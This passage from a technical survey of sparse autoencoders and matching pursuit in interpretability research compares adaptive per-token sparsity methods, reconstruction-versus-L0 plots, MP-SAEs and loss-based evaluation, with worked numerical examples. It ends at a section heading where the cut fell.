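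In a pursuit, Mutual Choice would again become the equal-gain rule. Feature Choice would need a separate minimum gain for each atom, set so that the atom meets its quota of tokens. These minimums are harder to calibrate, because rejecting an atom partway through a pursuit changes the residual and all the later picks. The quotas would also fix how often each atom appears, so nobody could use the result to measure how common a feature is. Ayonrinde tests neither version in a pursuit.

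### Approximate feature activation

Some SAEs set each token's number of atoms from that token alone, without a shared total. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) does this with sparsemax, which computes a separate cutoff from each token's scores. Lee and colleagues instead use the length of the token's activation vector.

With orthonormal atoms, the squared coefficients add up to the activation's energy. Lee and colleagues prove that this stays approximately true for atoms that are nearly orthogonal. If ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients, p the number of atoms and μ the coherence, then

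‖x‖² / (1 + μ(p − 1)) ≤ ‖z‖² ≤ ‖x‖² / (1 − μ(p − 1)).

This estimate is called approximate feature activation (AFA). The top-AFA SAE adds encoder outputs from largest to smallest until their combined norm is as close as possible to the norm of the centred input. An extra term in the training loss also pushes the two norms together.

The bound is too loose to justify this in practice. The dictionaries have 12,288 atoms, so the upper limit exists only if the coherence is below about 0.00008. Counting only the K active atoms would improve the bound, but at a coherence of 0.15 it would still cover at most seven atoms.

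Their results for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, show how many atoms the rule uses:

| SAE | Mean L0 | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.000174 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.000165 |
| top-AFA, loss weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.000164 |
| BatchTopK, k = 256 | 256 | 0.0237 |
| top-AFA, loss weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |

At the recommended loss weight, top-AFA used more than 2.5 times as many atoms as the space has dimensions, and about twice as many as BatchTopK used for the same error. A lower weight gave fewer atoms but much worse reconstruction. The method therefore replaces the setting k with a loss weight that affects L0 just as much.

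In MP, this rule would have no natural stopping point, because the squared coefficients of the steps add up to ‖x‖² only when the residual is zero. Stopping when they reach 90% of ‖x‖² would give the relative residual threshold from an earlier chapter.

The rule has a different problem with OMP, because refitting changes the coefficients. In the first chapter's two-atom example, OMP finds the correct coefficients of 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 5. The energy of x is 7.4, so the rule would call for more atoms even though the residual is already zero. Lee and colleagues do not test the rule with either algorithm.

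### AdaptiveK and text complexity

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set k from an estimate of how complex the text is. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, scores texts from 0 to 10 for complexity. The score combines vocabulary, sentence structure, density of ideas, specialised knowledge, logical structure and dependence on context.
2. A linear probe, here a ridge regression, learns to predict the score from the activation of the text's last token.
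3. An S-shaped curve turns the predicted score c into a count, k = 20 + 300 / (1 + exp(−6(c/10 − 0.5))).
4. The SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs.

The method assumes that complex texts need more features. Yao and colleagues support this with plots in which k rises with complexity, but the formula guarantees that k rises with the predicted score. In their examples, the formula gives k = 95 for a text with a predicted score of 3.18 and k = 298 for one with 9.19. They fine-tune the probe and the SAE together at the end, but a penalty keeps the reconstruction objective from disturbing the link between the probe and complexity. The probe predicts the scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 on the small model Pythia-70M. This means that activations carry information about complexity, but it doesn't show that complex texts need more atoms.

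Reconstruction error is a better test. Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK had lower error than seven other types of SAE at equal sparsity. But AdaptiveK also differs from those SAEs in its loss and training stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying k.

Their own experiments with the steepness of the curve on Gemma 2 2B come closer to isolating it. A steeper curve gives simple texts fewer atoms and complex texts more:

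| Steepness | Range of k | Mean k | Explained variance over the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

Explained variance rose by only 0.004, even though the mean k rose by 44. In another of their experiments, raising the mean k from 214 to 313 added 0.025. At that rate, 44 more atoms alone should have added about 0.011. Based on this rough estimate, there is no sign that moving atoms from simple texts to complex ones improved reconstruction.

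Yao and colleagues also trained their SAEs for only about 122 steps, using 250,000 activations in batches of 2,048. Stępień and colleagues trained for about 150,000 steps on the same model with a dictionary of the same size, and their BatchTopK SAE explained 88.2% of the variance with 76 atoms. The test data differed, but the gap is large enough that AdaptiveK's results may not hold for well-trained dictionaries.

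Outside evidence on the premise is mixed. Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found the lowest intrinsic dimension in scientific writing, at about 8, and the highest in creative and opinion writing, at about 10.5. AdaptiveK, by contrast, gives higher scores to text with technical terms and specialised knowledge, and one of its highest-scoring examples is a physics abstract. However, among stories by student writers, intrinsic dimension rose with proficiency, from an average of 9.5 to 12.5. Pedashenko and colleagues measure how the activations of a whole text spread out, so a text could have a low intrinsic dimension and still need many atoms for each token.

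The SoftSAE of Stępień and colleagues is a fairer test, because it learns k from the reconstruction error, without labels for input complexity. A small network predicts k for each input, and training penalizes a mean k above a set budget. On CLIP, the network gave more atoms to images with several objects or with text in them, and fewer to images of single birds on plain backgrounds. This supports the premise for images. However, SoftSAE did not improve reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B with a target of 40, it explained 84.6% of the variance with 36.7 atoms, while BatchTopK explained 85.7% with 38.3.

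In a pursuit, AdaptiveK would fix each token's atom count before the first step. That would keep the amount of computation predictable, but Yao and colleagues don't try it. The equal-gain rule could test AdaptiveK's premise without assuming it, because it would set each token's count from the gains alone. The user could then check whether the counts rise with the complexity scores among tokens with similar norms and positions in the text.

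## Plotting reconstruction against the number of atoms

Researchers usually compare SAEs and pursuit methods by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. Two different experiments produce similar-looking plots. For a decoding curve, researchers use a single trained dictionary to decompose the same activations with one atom, then two, and so on. For a retraining curve, they train a new dictionary for each L0 on the plot.

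A decoding curve shows how much each further atom improves the reconstruction, which helps in choosing k for an existing dictionary. A retraining curve is more useful for choosing a training method, because it shows what the method can achieve at each L0. Dictionaries trained at different values of k, such as 10 and 100, can have quite different atoms, so the decompositions at two points of a retraining curve may have no atoms in common.

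If training always found the best dictionary for its k, a method's decoding curve could never rise above its retraining curve, and the two would normally meet only at the k used in training. Comparing one method's decoding curve with another's retraining curve therefore favours the method whose dictionaries were retrained. All the curves in this chapter measure reconstruction. Google DeepMind also varied L0 but scored the results by the language model's loss, which the next chapter covers.

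### MP-SAEs on vision models

*From Flat to Hierarchical* compares MP-SAEs with other SAEs on four image models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. The SAEs were trained on each model's last-layer activations on ImageNet, with 25 times as many atoms as activation dimensions. At comparable L0, the MP-SAE had a higher R² than the others on all four models. The main text says only that the curves come from varying the sparsity level, which is true of either kind of curve.

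A second plot, a decoding curve, shows the error on DINOv2 activations as k changes after training. The MP-SAE's error fell with every increase in k. TopK SAEs sometimes got worse when k moved away from its training value, and ReLU SAEs levelled off.

All three behaviours follow from what happens when an encoder adds one more atom. If the residual is r and the new atom d gets coefficient a, the new error is

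‖r − a·d‖² = ‖r‖² − 2a⟨r, d⟩ + a².

MP sets the coefficient a to ⟨r, d⟩, so adding the atom reduces the error by a². A TopK encoder computes a from the original activation, without first subtracting what the other atoms explain. If a is positive, adding the atom reduces the error only when a is less than 2⟨r, d⟩.

For example, let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = 2d₁, and suppose the encoder's outputs are the inner products with x, which are 2 and 1.2. With k = 1, the reconstruction is exact. With k = 2, the encoder adds 1.2d₂, and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.44. MP would give d₂ a coefficient of zero because the first atom leaves no residual.

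Training a TopK SAE discourages such mistakes at the training k. But an output that ranks just below the cutoff has no effect on that token's reconstruction, so training doesn't correct its size on that token. When k is lowered instead, the encoder doesn't adjust the remaining coefficients to make up for the missing atoms. A ReLU SAE's curve levels off once it has used all its positive outputs, because it has no more atoms to add.

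MP's guarantee holds for any dictionary with atoms of length one, including a random one. A decoding curve that keeps improving therefore results from the algorithm and is not evidence that the dictionary is good.

The higher R² at equal L0 probably comes from how MP handles overlapping atoms, and it is not guaranteed in the same way. *From Flat to Hierarchical* measures overlap with the Babel function, which, for a given r, is the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and r others. The MP-SAE's full dictionary had higher values than those of ordinary SAEs, but the atoms it used together on one input had lower values. A pursuit rarely picks near-duplicates together, as the previous chapter explained, so training can fill the dictionary with many similar directions while MP still picks a few well-separated ones for each activation.

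### When the wrong dictionary has the lower error

A higher curve does not necessarily mean that an SAE has found better atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using synthetic data from a toy model with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features are active. Some tend to occur together, while others tend to exclude each other.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data at several values of L0. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, it learned mixtures of them. They then built an SAE whose atoms were the true features, also limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained L0-5 SAE on 100,000 samples. The SAE with the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the one with mixed features had an error of 2.73.

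A better encoder would not have improved the correct dictionary's reconstruction. When atoms are orthogonal, no method can do better than keeping the largest coefficients, so MP and OMP would have had the same problem. Five true features cannot represent all eleven, but a mixed atom can represent parts of several features at once.

A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Suppose there are two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, which always have a coefficient of 1. Out of ten tokens, six contain both features, one contains only f₁, one contains only f₂, and two contain neither. The correct dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). A tilted dictionary has (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). With one atom per token, the errors are:

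| Tokens | Error per token, correct dictionary | Error per token, tilted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with both features | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 with one feature | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Total over ten tokens | 6 | 0.96 |

Tilting lowers the total error because the two features usually occur together. Even a very small tilt helps, since the error on the six tokens falls in proportion to the angle, while the error on the other two rises with its square. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

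With enough atoms, the ranking reverses. The ten tokens contain 14 active features in total. If 14 atoms are divided among them, the correct dictionary leaves no error. The tilted dictionary needs two atoms for each of the eight tokens with any active features, or 16 in all, so with 14 it still has an error of 0.08.

When two features tend not to occur together, an atom that mixes them contains one feature minus some of the other. In a smaller toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2, training the SAE at an L0 of 1.8 caused mixing even though it started from the correct dictionary. In the larger model, setting L0 too high also damaged the dictionary, but less than setting it too low. Many atoms were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every atom was affected at 5.

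The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. The SAE learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11, but many atoms stayed wrong when it rose from 2 to 11. If k will change during training, it is therefore better to start high.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, not MP-SAEs. But the two-feature example doesn't depend on the encoder, so an MP-SAE trained with too few steps should also learn mixtures. An earlier chapter described a toy network in which raising L0 during training gave fewer correct atoms. Both experiments suggest there is a best L0 for training, but a reconstruction curve can't locate it because adding atoms lowers the error both below and above that value.

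### Looking for the right L0 in language models

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. If many atoms contain pieces of the same features, those atoms should point in more similar directions. They measured this by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

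They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each. On both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, the test that predicts properties of a text from a few atoms, also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs for large models have an L0 below 100, and by this evidence they use too few atoms per token.

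The figure of 200 is approximate. In the layer they used from Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly too low, not for finding an exact optimum. The measure also agreed less well with probing results at high L0. In another Gemma layer, the lowest similarity was near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At an L0 of 750, some atoms seemed to fire too often while others still fired too rarely, which suggests that no single L0 suits every atom.

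The measure would be harder to use on an MP-SAE, because high similarity between atoms would not necessarily mean that L0 is too low. MP handles similar atoms well, so the dictionary can contain many of them. One of Chanin's Gemma MP-SAEs uses 85 atoms per token, which looks low, but the figures are not directly comparable.

### More overlap and more explained variance

The toy model's features are orthogonal, so they lack the overlap that MP is good at handling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied this overlap in their synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench. They kept 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions increase the overlap. They trained each SAE with 4,096 atoms and an L0 of 25.

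For most SAEs, explained variance fell as the overlap grew. This is expected of an encoder that scores every atom in one pass, because greater overlap adds more interference from other active features to each score. Explained variance rose for MP-SAEs, but their atoms became less similar to the true features and worse at detecting when those features were active.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs fit the overlap itself. The chance level from the chapter on gain rules suggests how easy this is. Among 4,096 random atoms, the best one explains up to about 1.1% of a noise vector in 1,536 dimensions, but up to about 6.5% in 256 dimensions. At those rates, 25 steps would explain 24% of the noise in the larger space and 81% in the smaller one. These are upper estimates because later steps gain somewhat less, but the trend is the same as in the benchmark. A pursuit in a crowded space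 can reconstruct well with atoms unrelated to the data.

At the benchmark's standard 768 dimensions, the mismatch between the MP-SAEs' reconstruction and their atoms, described in the first chapter, held for L0 from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but detected features best, with an average F1 of up to about 0.88. Classifiers trained directly on the activations with correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect the features. MP-SAEs had one clear advantage in that they used every atom.

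The benchmark is an imperfect model of a network. It has four times as many true features as the SAEs have atoms, so some mixing is unavoidable, and nobody knows how much correlation or overlap to simulate. But all its features are linear directions, as SAEs assume, so a method that fits the wrong atoms there could easily do so in a real network.

### Consistency between training runs

Real networks have no known set of correct atoms to check an SAE against. One alternative is to train the same SAE several times from different random starting points and check whether it finds the same atoms each time. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this for six types of SAE and a new method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL).

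ConSDL has no trained encoder. For each activation, it searches for non-negative coefficients that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on their sum. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen atoms without the penalty. During training, it also discourages very similar atoms from being active together.

Choi and colleagues pair up the atoms from two runs and report two averages. Atom match is the cosine similarity between paired atoms, and coefficient match is the correlation between their coefficients across many inputs. With 12,288 atoms and an L0 of about 128 on CLIP, the results were:

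| Method | R² | Atom match | Coefficient match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| MP-SAE | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ConSDL | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The MP-SAE had the highest R² of the seven methods, but its coefficients agreed much less between runs than those of the TopK SAE. ConSDL had the lowest R² and the highest consistency. In a separate experiment at this setting, ConSDL's coefficient match was 0.66, still well above the MP-SAE's. Choosing a method by R² alone would therefore select one whose decomposition of an individual image is among the least repeatable.

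The MP-SAE's atoms were fairly consistent, so the disagreement mostly concerns which atoms it uses and how strongly. This is plausible for a greedy algorithm, because when two atoms fit almost equally well, a slight difference between dictionaries can change the first pick, which changes the residual and all the later picks. About a fifth of the MP-SAE's atoms were near-duplicates of others, which makes such near-ties more common. Duplicates can also inflate the atom match, as Choi and colleagues show for a version of ConSDL without the penalty on similar atoms.

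The table has a weakness, because it mixes the two kinds of curve. The TopK SAE trained at the L0 shown. The MP-SAE trained with 10 or 32 steps, and the pursuit then continued until it reached 128 atoms. Results at other values of L0 make this visible:

| L0 on CLIP | TopK R² | TopK atom match | MP-SAE R² | MP-SAE atom match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
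| 128 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The MP-SAE's R² column comes from decoding with the same trained dictionary at different numbers of atoms, so its atom match stays the same. The TopK SAE was retrained for each number of atoms. The comparison favored the TopK SAE, but the MP-SAE still matched or beat it. The results don't show how consistent an MP-SAE would be if it were trained with 128 steps.

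Consistency across runs doesn't prove that the atoms are correct either. In synthetic tests, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more consistent atoms also recovered more of the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90. But the mixing in the toy model with 11 active features comes from correlations in the data, which are the same in every run, so separate runs could agree on wrong atoms.

Their synthetic tests also show that R² can be a good or a bad guide to the atoms, depending on the data. Each sample combined about 60 atoms in 768 dimensions, and atom match here compares the learned dictionary with the true one:

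| True dictionary | MP-SAE R² | MP-SAE atom match | TopK R² | TopK atom match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 atoms, equally common | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 12,288 atoms, equally common | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3,072 atoms, some much more common | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the MP-SAE reconstructed better because it had found nearly all the true atoms. In the second, neither SAE found them, since 0.18 is close to the score expected from random directions, but the MP-SAE still explained 17 percentage points more of the variance than the TopK SAE. In the third, the MP-SAE failed on both measures, although the TopK SAE had the advantage of using 90 atoms per sample, compared with about 60 for the MP-SAE. ConSDL reached an atom match of at least 0.97 in all three settings.

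### The case for MP-SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the MP-SAE as a tool for finding features that form a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", and explicitly not as a superior type of SAE. Earlier work suggested that networks represent a general concept and its more specific versions in orthogonal directions, while concepts on the same level may overlap. A pursuit suits this structure because it can subtract the general concept before searching for the specific one.

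The main test of this idea used 20 synthetic features. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific features each. When features on the same level overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs blended the specific features with the general ones. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels separate but distorted the similarities within a level. Only the MP-SAE both kept the levels separate and preserved the similarities within them. With strong overlap, the MP-SAE also became less accurate, and it eventually preserved the hierarchy at the expense of the similarities within each level.

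The two tests arrange their features differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict SynthSAEBench. Both use a hierarchy of features, but in SynthSAEBench it only determines which features can be active together, and their directions are nearly random. In the 20-feature test, the directions also follow the hierarchy, a kind of geometry that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge their benchmark doesn't model. Which result applies to a real network depends on how the network arranges its features, which neither synthetic test can determine.

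CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space, provides further evidence. Ordinary SAEs trained on both mostly learned atoms that respond only to images or only to text. The MP-SAE learned many that respond to both, possibly because the pursuit first removes what is specific to images or text and then finds what they share. The variety of atom combinations also kept growing with k in the MP-SAE, while it levelled off in other SAEs. Neither result depends on reconstruction error, so both are better evidence about the atoms than a reconstruction curve. However, atoms that a pursuit picks by chance would also respond to both images and text and add variety, so it is still necessary to check that the atoms have a clear meaning.

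Independent support comes from the probing tests of Choi and colleagues. They predicted image categories from the five most useful atoms of each dictionary. In the largest dictionaries, the MP-SAE scored highest on both vision models, with 0.57 on CLIP and 0.54 on DINOv2. The next-best methods scored 0.55 and 0.53. On language models, the MP-SAE scored lowest. With one atom, it reached 0.67 on Pythia-160M, while the other methods scored between 0.70 and 0.73, and the gap on GPT-2 Small was slightly larger. (The vision and language scores use different scales.)

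This split may explain much of the disagreement over MP-SAEs. Their best results come mainly from vision models, where the higher reconstruction curve comes with atoms that are at least as useful for classification. The poor probing results in Chanin's experiment come from a language model, where the reconstruction curve is also higher but the atoms are less useful for classification.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* also names situations in which MP-SAEs may do badly, including features without a hierarchy, heavily entangled features and extreme noise.

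### Pooled and per-token explained variance

The vertical axis of these plots can mislead even when the dictionary is right. Explained variance can be pooled over a dataset or averaged over tokens. For activations that are already centred, the unexplained shares are

pooled: Σ‖r_t‖² / Σ‖x_t‖²

per token: the average of ‖r_t‖² / ‖x_t‖²

where t runs over the tokens. Subtracting either share from one gives the explained variance. SynthSAEBench and Choi and colleagues both use the pooled version.

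The pooled share is also an average over tokens, but it weights each token by its energy. Of the total energy of the example activations A, B and C, 98% belongs to C. The pooled curve therefore describes C and almost ignores B:

| Atoms per token | Unexplained, pooled | Unexplained, per-token mean | Unexplained in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 43.3% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 23.8% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 36.0% |
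| 4 | 1.4% | 8.8% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 12.0% |

At k = 3, a plot of pooled explained variance would show 97.4%, although the reconstruction misses more than a third of B's energy. The per-token mean is 86.4%. In a real dataset, a few massive activations can have the same effect as C.

The choice can also change which stopping rule appears to be best. The previous chapter divided twelve atoms among the three activations in different ways, all with a mean L0 of 4:

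| Division of twelve atoms | Atoms for A, B, C | Unexplained, pooled | Unexplained, per-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 4, 4, 4 | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| Equal gain in energy | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Equal gain as a share of each token's energy | 3, 6, 3 | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Each shared budget performs best on the measure it minimises. The budget based on shares performs worst on the pooled measure, behind even the fixed count. Plotting only one of the two measures therefore partly determines which method looks best.

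Centring creates some very short vectors, and a few of them can dominate the per-token mean. The median is less sensitive to them, as is the share of tokens below a threshold such as 80% explained.

Explained variance also depends on where the pursuit starts. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic test with 3,072 atoms and the most uneven frequencies, the MP-SAE had an R² of −0.31, which is worse than always predicting the mean. MP never raises the error, so a pursuit that started from the mean could not have ended with a negative R², and this one presumably started far from the mean.

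### What a fair plot must state

A reader can only interpret a curve of reconstruction against L0 if the plot or its caption gives the following:

- Whether each curve uses one dictionary or a new one for each point. A decoding curve should mark the k used in training.
- The stopping rule, and whether the horizontal axis counts steps or distinct atoms. In one synthetic test by Choi and colleagues, MP-SAEs ran 60 steps but used 57.7 atoms on average. If the count varies between tokens, the plot should give its spread as well as its mean.
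- Whether the explained variance is pooled or per token, what the pursuit subtracts before it starts, and whether the data include massive activations. Plotting both versions takes no extra pursuit runs.
- The size of each dictionary, the amount of training data and the number of training runs. A difference of 0.01 in R² means little without the variation between runs.
- The compute per token. On an H100, Choi and colleagues measured 29 microseconds per token for an MP-SAE with 128 atoms on CLIP and 0.35 for a TopK SAE, so equal L0 can hide an 80-fold difference in computation.
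- The curve for a random dictionary of the same size, decoded by the same pursuit on the same activations. It shows how much of the reconstruction needs no learned atoms at all.
- At least one measure of the atoms themselves at the same values of L0, such as probing accuracy, consistency between runs or, on synthetic data, the match with the true features.

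## Checking the choice against the model's own loss

A reconstruction with a small error can still leave out something that affects the network's output. To check for this, researchers replace the activation at the chosen layer with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The next-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that comes next, averaged over a text. The simplest measure of damage is the increase in this loss. The other common measure, the KL divergence, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the original model gives token v the probability P(v) and the modified model gives it Q(v), the KL divergence is the sum of P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens.

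The loss can stay the same when the model's predictions change. If both versions of the model give the correct token a probability of 0.3 but give all the other tokens different probabilities, the loss is the same, but the KL divergence is positive. The SAE in *ScopeSAE* (2026) discards parts of the activation that don't help prediction. Its reconstructions brought the loss below that of the unmodified model, but with 64 atoms their KL divergence was about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE. The KL divergence is therefore the better check on whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behavior.

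### Loss recovered

Many papers report loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activation, usually by setting it to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_recon) / (L_zero − L_clean).

Here L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_recon is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means it is no better than setting the activations to zero.

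High scores are easy to get because deletion raises the loss so much. One of Google DeepMind's SAEs for GPT-2 XL raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while deletion raised it above 10. With L_zero = 10, the score is 6.94/7.12, or about 97.5%. But the SAE's increase of 0.18 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 16%.

The losses reported in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) show how much the baseline matters. The small model Pythia-70M has a clean loss of 3.44. Deleting the activations at layer 3 raises it to 12.73, which is worse than the 10.8 the model would get by giving all of its roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability. An ordinary SAE at that layer recovered 94.7% of the loss, but this still corresponds to an increase of 0.49 over the clean loss, or a 39% lower probability for the correct token. The baseline also changes between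 layers. An increase of 0.3 counts as 96.8% recovered at layer 3 but 94.5% at layer 1, where deletion raises the loss only to 8.93.

The part of the network being reconstructed matters even more. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream (unrelated to a pursuit's residual). Google DeepMind points out that deleting one layer's output in a deep model usually does little harm, while deleting the whole residual stream is extremely destructive. Loss recovered is therefore comparable only between methods applied to the same activations of the same model, and this includes the ITDA scores in an earlier chapter. *Gemma Scope* (2024) uses the plain increase in loss as its main measure instead of loss recovered. But a large error in one layer's output is only a small error in the residual stream, so a poor reconstruction of a minor layer can look harmless by this measure.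 Publishing L_clean, L_recon and L_zero lets readers calculate either measure.

### Google DeepMind's test of gradient pursuit

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested pursuit on fixed SAE dictionaries, a method it calls inference-time optimisation. The team trained several SAEs with different sparsity penalties on a one-layer language model, discarded their encoders and used gradient pursuit to choose atoms and coefficients. For each dictionary, they varied the target L0 and measured the loss recovered.

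Gradient pursuit generally recovered much more loss than the original encoders at the same L0. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when the pursuit used far fewer atoms. The team also compared dictionaries without pursuit by keeping only the k largest outputs of each encoder. At a test L0 of 20, a dictionary trained with about 100 active atoms still beat one trained with 20. They found similar results in larger models and other parts of the network.

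The k used for decoding doesn't have to match the k used in training, and training with more atoms may be better. *Sparse but Wrong* also found that training with too low an L0 damages a dictionary, though in its toy model the damaged dictionary had the lower error at low L0. The difference may come from the measure (loss instead of error) or from the training method, since a sparsity penalty does not optimise the dictionary for a fixed number of atoms.

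The team also ran the control recommended in the previous chapter, a random dictionary of the same size. It performed very poorly, so the trained dictionaries' scores don't come from the algorithm alone.

Next, the team compared the coefficients from gradient pursuit with those from the encoder, for one interpretable atom of an SAE with an L0 of about 40. The two agreed closely when the atom was strongly active, but hardly at all when weakly active. Gradient pursuit also often picked different atoms from the encoder, especially weak ones. This matters when choosing a stopping rule, because raising k mostly adds weak atoms, which depend most on the algorithm.

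Comparing the methods at equal L0 also favours gradient pursuit somewhat. SAE encoders often produce many tiny coefficients that raise L0 without improving the reconstruction, while gradient pursuit tends to give each atom it selects a fairly large coefficient.

A commenter on the post suspected that the improvement came from "extra uninterpretable hacks" at low activation levels, not from finding interpretable features more reliably. They proposed zeroing all coefficients below a threshold, such as 3, for both methods, and predicted that gradient pursuit would then lose its advantage.

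The team replied that they had already tried two simpler fixes. One kept the encoder's k largest atoms and optimised only their coefficients. The other rescaled the coefficients to correct shrinkage, these encoders' tendency to make them too small. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so the team concluded that it also chooses better atoms. They expected the proposed threshold to make little difference because gradient pursuit produces few small coefficients. They also suspected that the encoder's weak activations were the less meaningful ones.

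The reply is good evidence that the gain doesn't come only from adjusting coefficients. But it doesn't include results from the proposed test, and a choice of atoms that gives a lower loss isn't necessarily better for interpretation. The team looked at a few examples by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability, but they didn't run a blind comparison. The commenter's test would be easy to run today by applying the minimum coefficient from the chapter on gain rules to both methods.

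### The gap between encoders and iterative solvers

The amortisation gap is the difference between an encoder's coefficients and the best sparse coefficients for the same dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an ordinary SAE encoder always has this gap when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. The encoder computes a score for each of N features from an activation with only M dimensions, so the scores can vary in only M independent ways. Adjusting each score separately afterwards cannot recover every sparse combination of features. An iterative solver does not have this limit because it can compare atoms with one another.

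The theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is. In a synthetic test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues gave each method the true dictionary, and optimising the coefficients for each input came closest to the true coefficients. They also trained three methods on GPT-2 Small to test whether stronger encoders produce less interpretable atoms. A second language model wrote a description of each atom and then used it to predict when the atom would be active. The median F1 of these predictions was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and an iterative solver, and 0.83 for an encoder with one extra hidden layer. So a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily make atoms less interpretable, although the iterative solver was not a pursuit and was probably not well tuned.

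Mendoza-Smith measured the gap in terms of loss by running OMP with 64 atoms on frozen dictionaries. In the Expander dictionaries, each atom has only d non-zero coordinates out of 2,048, which saves memory but restricts the directions it can take. The ordinary dictionary in the table has no such restriction, but it has only 816 atoms.

| Model and dictionary | Loss recovered, encoder | Loss recovered, OMP | Share of the encoder's loss increase removed |
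|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Expander, d = 7 | 0.828 | 0.901 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Expander, d = 102 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 0.945 | 0.952 | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Expander, d = 7 | 0.608 | 0.726 | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Expander, d = 102 | 0.758 | 0.798 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 0.873 | 0.880 | 6% |

OMP helped in every case, but much less with the ordinary dictionaries. These had fewer atoms than dimensions, which is not typical of SAEs, and OMP could help more with a larger dictionary. On Pythia-70M, where the ordinary dictionary had 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, OMP reduced the average relative length of the error from 0.343 to 0.270. But those SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, and a briefly trained encoder is easier to improve on.

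For well-trained SAEs, the gain appears small. Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, giving each token as many atoms as the original encoder used. This lowered unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. They suspect that gradient pursuit mostly corrects easy errors such as shrinkage, since Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations.

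A better solver also cannot make up for wrong atoms. In controlled experiments, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced SAE encoders with an iterative solver and found no meaningful improvement in recovering the true features, because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Choi and colleagues re-optimised the coefficients for fixed dictionaries. The match with the true coefficients improved by up to about 0.2, with larger gains for dictionaries closer to the true one. If changing the stopping rule or the algorithm barely changes the loss, the dictionary is probably what limits it.

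### Why equal errors can have unequal effects

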